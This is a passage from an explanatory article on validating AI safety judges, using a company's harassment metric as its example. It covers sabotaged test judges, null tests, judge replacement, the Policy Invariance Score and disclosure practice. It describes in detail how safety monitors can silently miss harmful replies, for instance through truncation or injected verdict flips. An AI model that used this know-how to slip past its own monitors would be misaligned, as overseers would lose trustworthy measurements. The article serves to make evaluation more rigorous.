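| Always answers "safe" | Reruns, layout changes, paraphrases | Any harassing anchor |
| Flags replies that contain a listed insult | Reversals that add or remove a listed insult | A polite threat; "I was an idiot to set two deadlines" |
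| Flags replies longer than 50 words | Reruns, layout changes | A short insult; a long polite reply |
| Flags scores *below* 0.5 | Most reruns, layout changes and paraphrases | Any clear anchor |
| Reads only the first 100 words | Every test on a short draft | A long reply with an insult at the end |
| Receives the request and the reply in each other's places | Cases where both are rude or both are polite | A rude request with a polite reply |
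| Receives no policy | Cases that any sensible definition would settle | Insults to invented characters under two policies |

The first three broken judges are a few lines of ordinary code, and the fourth can reuse saved scores. The last three need 396 calls to the real model. The prompt checks in the parser layer should also catch those three, but running the live set on them shows whether that set would catch them if the prompt checks failed. It may not always, because a capable model might notice that the request and reply are swapped and judge the right text anyway.

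Some judges shorten their input by design. The judge prompt published in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes the full record of the agent's actions but cuts off the accompanying context at 8,000 characters. If the company's judge had a similar limit and the company's longest anchor were 2,000 characters, none of its tests could reveal what the judge misses beyond the limit.

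Broken judges like these are easy to catch, so the company should also try a milder fault. For example, it could add code that changes one in ten "harassing" verdicts to "safe", always for the same texts. This would cut reported harassment by a tenth, but there is a 28% chance that it would affect none of the 12 harassing anchors, so a suite that catches every judge in the table could still miss it.

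*Mubric* puts faults into replies and treats the rubric as the test suite that should catch them. A language model compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and the tool turned the defects the model found into 201 reusable instructions for damaging a good reply. If a defect barely lowers the score, *Mubric* revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if it penalizes the defects more. Its rubrics picked the better of two replies in 57.3% of evaluations, 7.5 percentage points more than the best rival method. *Mubric* left out safety tasks because the right answer may depend on a policy that the task doesn't state. The company has a written policy, so it could use the same approach to find kinds of harassment that the policy doesn't clearly cover.

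### Null tests

A null test gives the judge an input in which there is nothing to find. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami and colleagues name the resulting error after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. As described earlier, their judges read two identical replies and should have called a tie. The study's main result is that passing this test doesn't make a judge useful. The same judges also compared the benchmark's preferred reply with a rejected one of similar length, under neutral instructions and under strict ones that allowed a winner only if it had a material advantage:

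| Judge | Instructions | Chose a winner between identical replies | Chose the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |

To pass the second test, a judge needed a lower confidence limit of at least 75%. Both judges passed with neutral instructions and failed with strict ones, although Qwen3.6 missed by only half a point. With strict instructions, Qwen2.5's wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 out of 204, but its ties rose from 1 to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a missed difference. Two other judges later passed the second test under both sets of instructions, so strict instructions don't always make a judge fail.

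Averages hid two other problems. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but chose a winner in all 80 pairs where both replies were blank. The combined error rate of 67% makes the judge look unreliable on ordinary text, but all its errors were on blank replies. In a larger experiment with 485 tasks, another judge passed both tests overall under the strict instructions, yet it chose the preferred reply in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) about following precise instructions.

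The harassment judge reads one reply at a time, so it needs a different null test. The company could give it blank replies, recipes and train timetables, and report the results for blank replies separately. To test comparisons between chatbots, the company could submit the same 500 replies twice, as if they came from two chatbots, so that the true difference is zero. If five verdicts differ between the runs and each change is equally likely to go either way, the percentages of replies flagged in the two runs would normally be within about 0.9 points of each other (1.96 × √5 / 500). A two-point gap, such as 4% versus 6%, would then be too large to attribute to the judge's random variation.

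### Replacing the judge

Switching to a newer judge can change a reported figure without making it more accurate, though developers often treat the switch as an upgrade. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human judgments. They compared each model with the next larger size or the next release, using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. Only two of 18 comparisons showed a clear improvement, and both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest model to 61.7% with the second smallest.

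On the datasets where judges compared two replies, each MiniMax release was within 2.2 points of the one before. Larger models weren't always better. On one of the four datasets, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human ratings 53.0% of the time and the smallest 59.5%, although the intervals overlap. Better judges still had some biases. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two replies swapped places, compared with 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

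These datasets cover general quality, not safety. Zhang used three judge models on HarmBench, and GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. However, each judge had different prompts, and GLM-5 was given the wordings that also produced the highest rates with Sonnet. We therefore can't tell from this study how much of the gap came from the model rather than the prompts.

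A replacement judge can also fail badly while the software keeps producing plausible numbers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined a change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a system that scored proposals and selected the top 30%. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected group changed. According to the paper, an audit of about 200 calls on anchor cases could identify this kind of failure before deployment.

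Anchors also help explain why a figure has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) mixes human-labelled items into a judge's regular work. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge, not the chatbot. *PromptOps* points out that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when users start sending different kinds of requests. Fixed anchors can't detect this, so the company also has to label some recent replies.

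Running the old and new judges on the same stored replies can also help explain why a figure changed. Suppose the harassment figure rises from 4% to 6% in the month the company switches judges. If the new judge also flags 6% of the previous month's replies, the rise probably comes from the switch. The company can then publish the new judge's figures for both months.

### The Judge Card and the Policy Invariance Score

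Weng and colleagues propose publishing a Judge Card with every safety judge. The card records the model version, the test date, the policy, the items, the temperature, and the rules for parsing and retries. It also reports the jitter, the excess flip rate for each rewording with its confidence interval, the judge's response to strict and lenient policies, and the number of unreadable outputs.

The card also includes a summary called the Policy Invariance Score (PIS), which runs from 0 to 1:

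PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate across all equivalent rewordings, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of verdict changes between the strict and lenient policies that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips that are "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear records under equivalent wording.

For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, R is 0.992 and U is 0.179:

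PIS = 1 − 5 × (0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.0537) = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

The study labels scores of 0.8 and above "Robust", 0.6 to 0.8 "Moderate", 0.4 to 0.6 "Fragile" and anything lower "Unreliable". GPT-5.4-mini is therefore "Moderate", while GPT-5.6-sol, whose verdicts changed no more often under equivalent rewordings than on reruns, is "Fragile":

| Judge | Lost for excess flips | Lost for wrong direction | Lost for unreasonable flips | PIS |
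|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.6-sol lost points only because 31% of its flips were unreasonable, a figure that includes flips due to jitter. U, the share of flips that are unreasonable, doesn't measure how often a judge flips, so a judge can become more consistent and still score lower. Suppose a judge has 100 flips, 31 of them unreasonable. Its PIS is 0.54 if it loses no other points. If a new version eliminates 50 of the other 69 flips, U rises from 31% to 62% and the PIS falls to 0.07. The number of unreasonable flips divided by the number of clear records tested would be a better measure.

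Excess flips have the largest weight, 0.4, but unreasonable flips often lower the score more, because E is a share of all verdicts and is usually a few per cent, while U is often 20% or more. A judge would need an excess flip rate of 23% to lose as many points as GPT-5.6-sol lost for its unreasonable flips. Weng and colleagues say that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They also tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini nearly always ranked first among the four small judges. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but the problem with U remains because the formula still included it.

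The multiplier of 5 was chosen so that the worst result in the study would come out near zero. The choice affects the labels but not the ranking. With a multiplier of 2, GPT-5.6-sol would score 0.81 and count as "Robust".

The score also omits how much a judge responds to a change in policy, because R only measures the direction of the response. A judge that always answered "unsafe" would have no flips, so R and U would both be zero divided by zero. Software that replaced these undefined values with R = 1 and U = 0 would give this useless judge a perfect score.

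A PIS also applies only to one policy and one date. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28 under the study's first policy and 0.66 under its second, overtaking GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.64. When the researchers later repeated the first test, DeepSeek scored 0.48. The individual results on the card are more useful than the PIS, and a developer can publish them without it.

### What to publish with the figure

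Many publications leave out basic facts about their judges. *LLJ Cards* (2026) finds that studies refer to "ChatGPT" without a version, omit settings or give only part of the prompt. It recommends reporting the model's version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompts and the scoring function. Yang and colleagues add to this list the number of readable outputs and the rule for handling unreadable ones.

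For the harassment metric, a full disclosure could look like this (the ranges for prompts and reruns are invented):

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Result and denominator | The judge flagged 20 of 500 replies, with no unreadable outputs |
| Judge configuration | Model version and dates of use, temperature, full prompt and policy, parser, retry rule, threshold of 0.5 |
| Errors against human labels | Reviewers found harassment in 15 of 20 flagged replies and 2 of 100 unflagged ones, so the estimated true rate is 4.9% (about 3% to 10%) |
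| Random variation | Verdicts differed on 1% of replies when the judge read them again |
| Effect of irrelevant changes | Excess flip rate and interval for layout, paraphrase and policy wording |
| Effect of relevant changes | Separate pass counts for added and removed insults |
| Effect of the prompt | Five equivalent prompts gave rates from 3.4% to 5.2% |
| Changes since the last report | Both judges' figures for the same replies, if the judge is new |

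Zhang suggested reporting the range across prompts but notes that nobody has yet tested whether it makes benchmarks more useful. Readers would at least see that a one-point difference between two chatbots could depend on the wording of the judge prompt. But the range isn't a confidence interval for the true rate, because all five prompts could miss the same polite threats.

### Using the results in a safety argument

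*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines what a judge can contribute to a safety argument, which links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. In the paper's imaginary hospital, one AI agent summarises a patient's risks under anaesthetic, specialist agents write their own summaries, and a judge scores how well the summaries agree. The score could be high even if every agent missed the same fact. For instance, the high oxygen levels used in surgery can cause fatal lung damage in a patient who once took the cancer drug bleomycin, but all the agents might fail to mention the drug.

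The score is a weighted average of five parts, with critical risks weighted 30%. If the first agent misses one critical risk that a specialist found, that part is capped at 0.4. The total could still reach 82 out of 100 with full marks elsewhere, so the design also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. Clegg and colleagues want developers to justify such weights and to show that a high score in one part can't hide a dangerous failure in another. The same reasoning supports the separate limits in the company's full suite.

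They also don't accept a model's explanation of how it reached a score as evidence that it calculated the score that way. The company should therefore use ordinary code to apply the threshold and compute the percentage, and keep the judge's original outputs so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

Test results are most useful in a safety argument when they address a specific alternative explanation. Suppose the company claims that an update reduced harassment from 6% to 4%. A critic could suggest that the judge changed between the two measurements. Stable results on the fixed anchors would make that unlikely. The critic could also suggest that the updated chatbot is just as hostile but writes in a style that the judge scores more leniently. To test this, the company could rewrite harassing replies from the old version in the new version's style, have reviewers confirm that they are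 still harassing, and check whether the judge still flags them. If the judge misses many of them, the company should withdraw the claim until people have labelled a random sample of replies from both versions.
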